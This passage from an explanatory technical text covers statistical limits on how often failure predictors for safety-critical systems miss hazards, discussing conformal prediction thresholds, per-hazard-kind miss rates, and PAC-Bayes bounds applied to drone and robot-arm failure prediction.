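A perfect score on 30 failures therefore allows a miss rate of up to about 10%. This limit holds only if the failures are independent and typical of real use. *KnowSafe*'s 30-minute forecast missed none of 6,545 hazardous runs, which would put the limit at about 0.05%. But those runs came from a grid of faults on only 20 simulated patients, so they are weak evidence about a new patient or a new kind of fault.

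Conformal prediction can also limit misses if the engineer ranks the scores of hazards instead of successes, as Mootz and colleagues did for the maze. Missing at most 2% of hazards requires at least 49 hazards not used in training. With exactly 49, the threshold is the lowest of their scores. Mootz and colleagues had 598 and used the 11th lowest. As with false alarms, the 2% is an average over possible calibration sets. With 49 hazards, about one set in twenty would give a threshold with a true miss rate above 5.9%.

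A predictor can meet a limit on its overall miss rate and still miss many hazards of one kind. In the maze, the filter on the finished world model missed 15.3% of the hazards caused by the block, but only 1.8% of all hazards, because most involved the walls. With the separate network, the miss rate for the block was 2.9%. A predictor for an insulin pump could likewise have a low overall miss rate but often miss one rare fault. Guaranteeing a miss rate for each kind of hazard requires enough examples of each.

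Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022) built such limits into the training of a failure predictor in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*. The predictor uses a robot's sequence of sensor readings, and the robot's controller can be a black box. The training data include both successes and failures, and the method gives separate upper limits for false alarms and misses. They tested it on a drone flying between obstacles and a robot arm grasping objects.

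The limits come from *PAC-Bayes* theory, which bounds how much worse a model can do on new cases than on its training data. The theory applies to a predictor whose weights are drawn at random from a distribution $P$. A common form of the bound is

$$\text{error on new cases} \le \text{error in training} + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, P_0) + \ln(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}}$$

which holds with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. Here $N$ is the number of training environments, and $\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, P_0)$ measures how far training moved the weights from a distribution $P_0$ chosen beforehand. With $N = 1{,}000$, a KL term of 5 and $\delta = 0.01$, the second part is about 8 percentage points, so a training error of 5% guarantees an error of at most 13% on new cases. If only 100 of the environments led to failure, applying the same formula to those alone would add about 25 points to the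 miss rate.

The bound assumes that the training environments and the later ones are independent draws from the same distribution. That distribution need not be known, and the bound still holds for new arrangements of obstacles drawn from it. But if the drone trained in rooms with upright cylinders and later flies through a forest, the calculated limit no longer applies, and the operator could not tell this from the formula.
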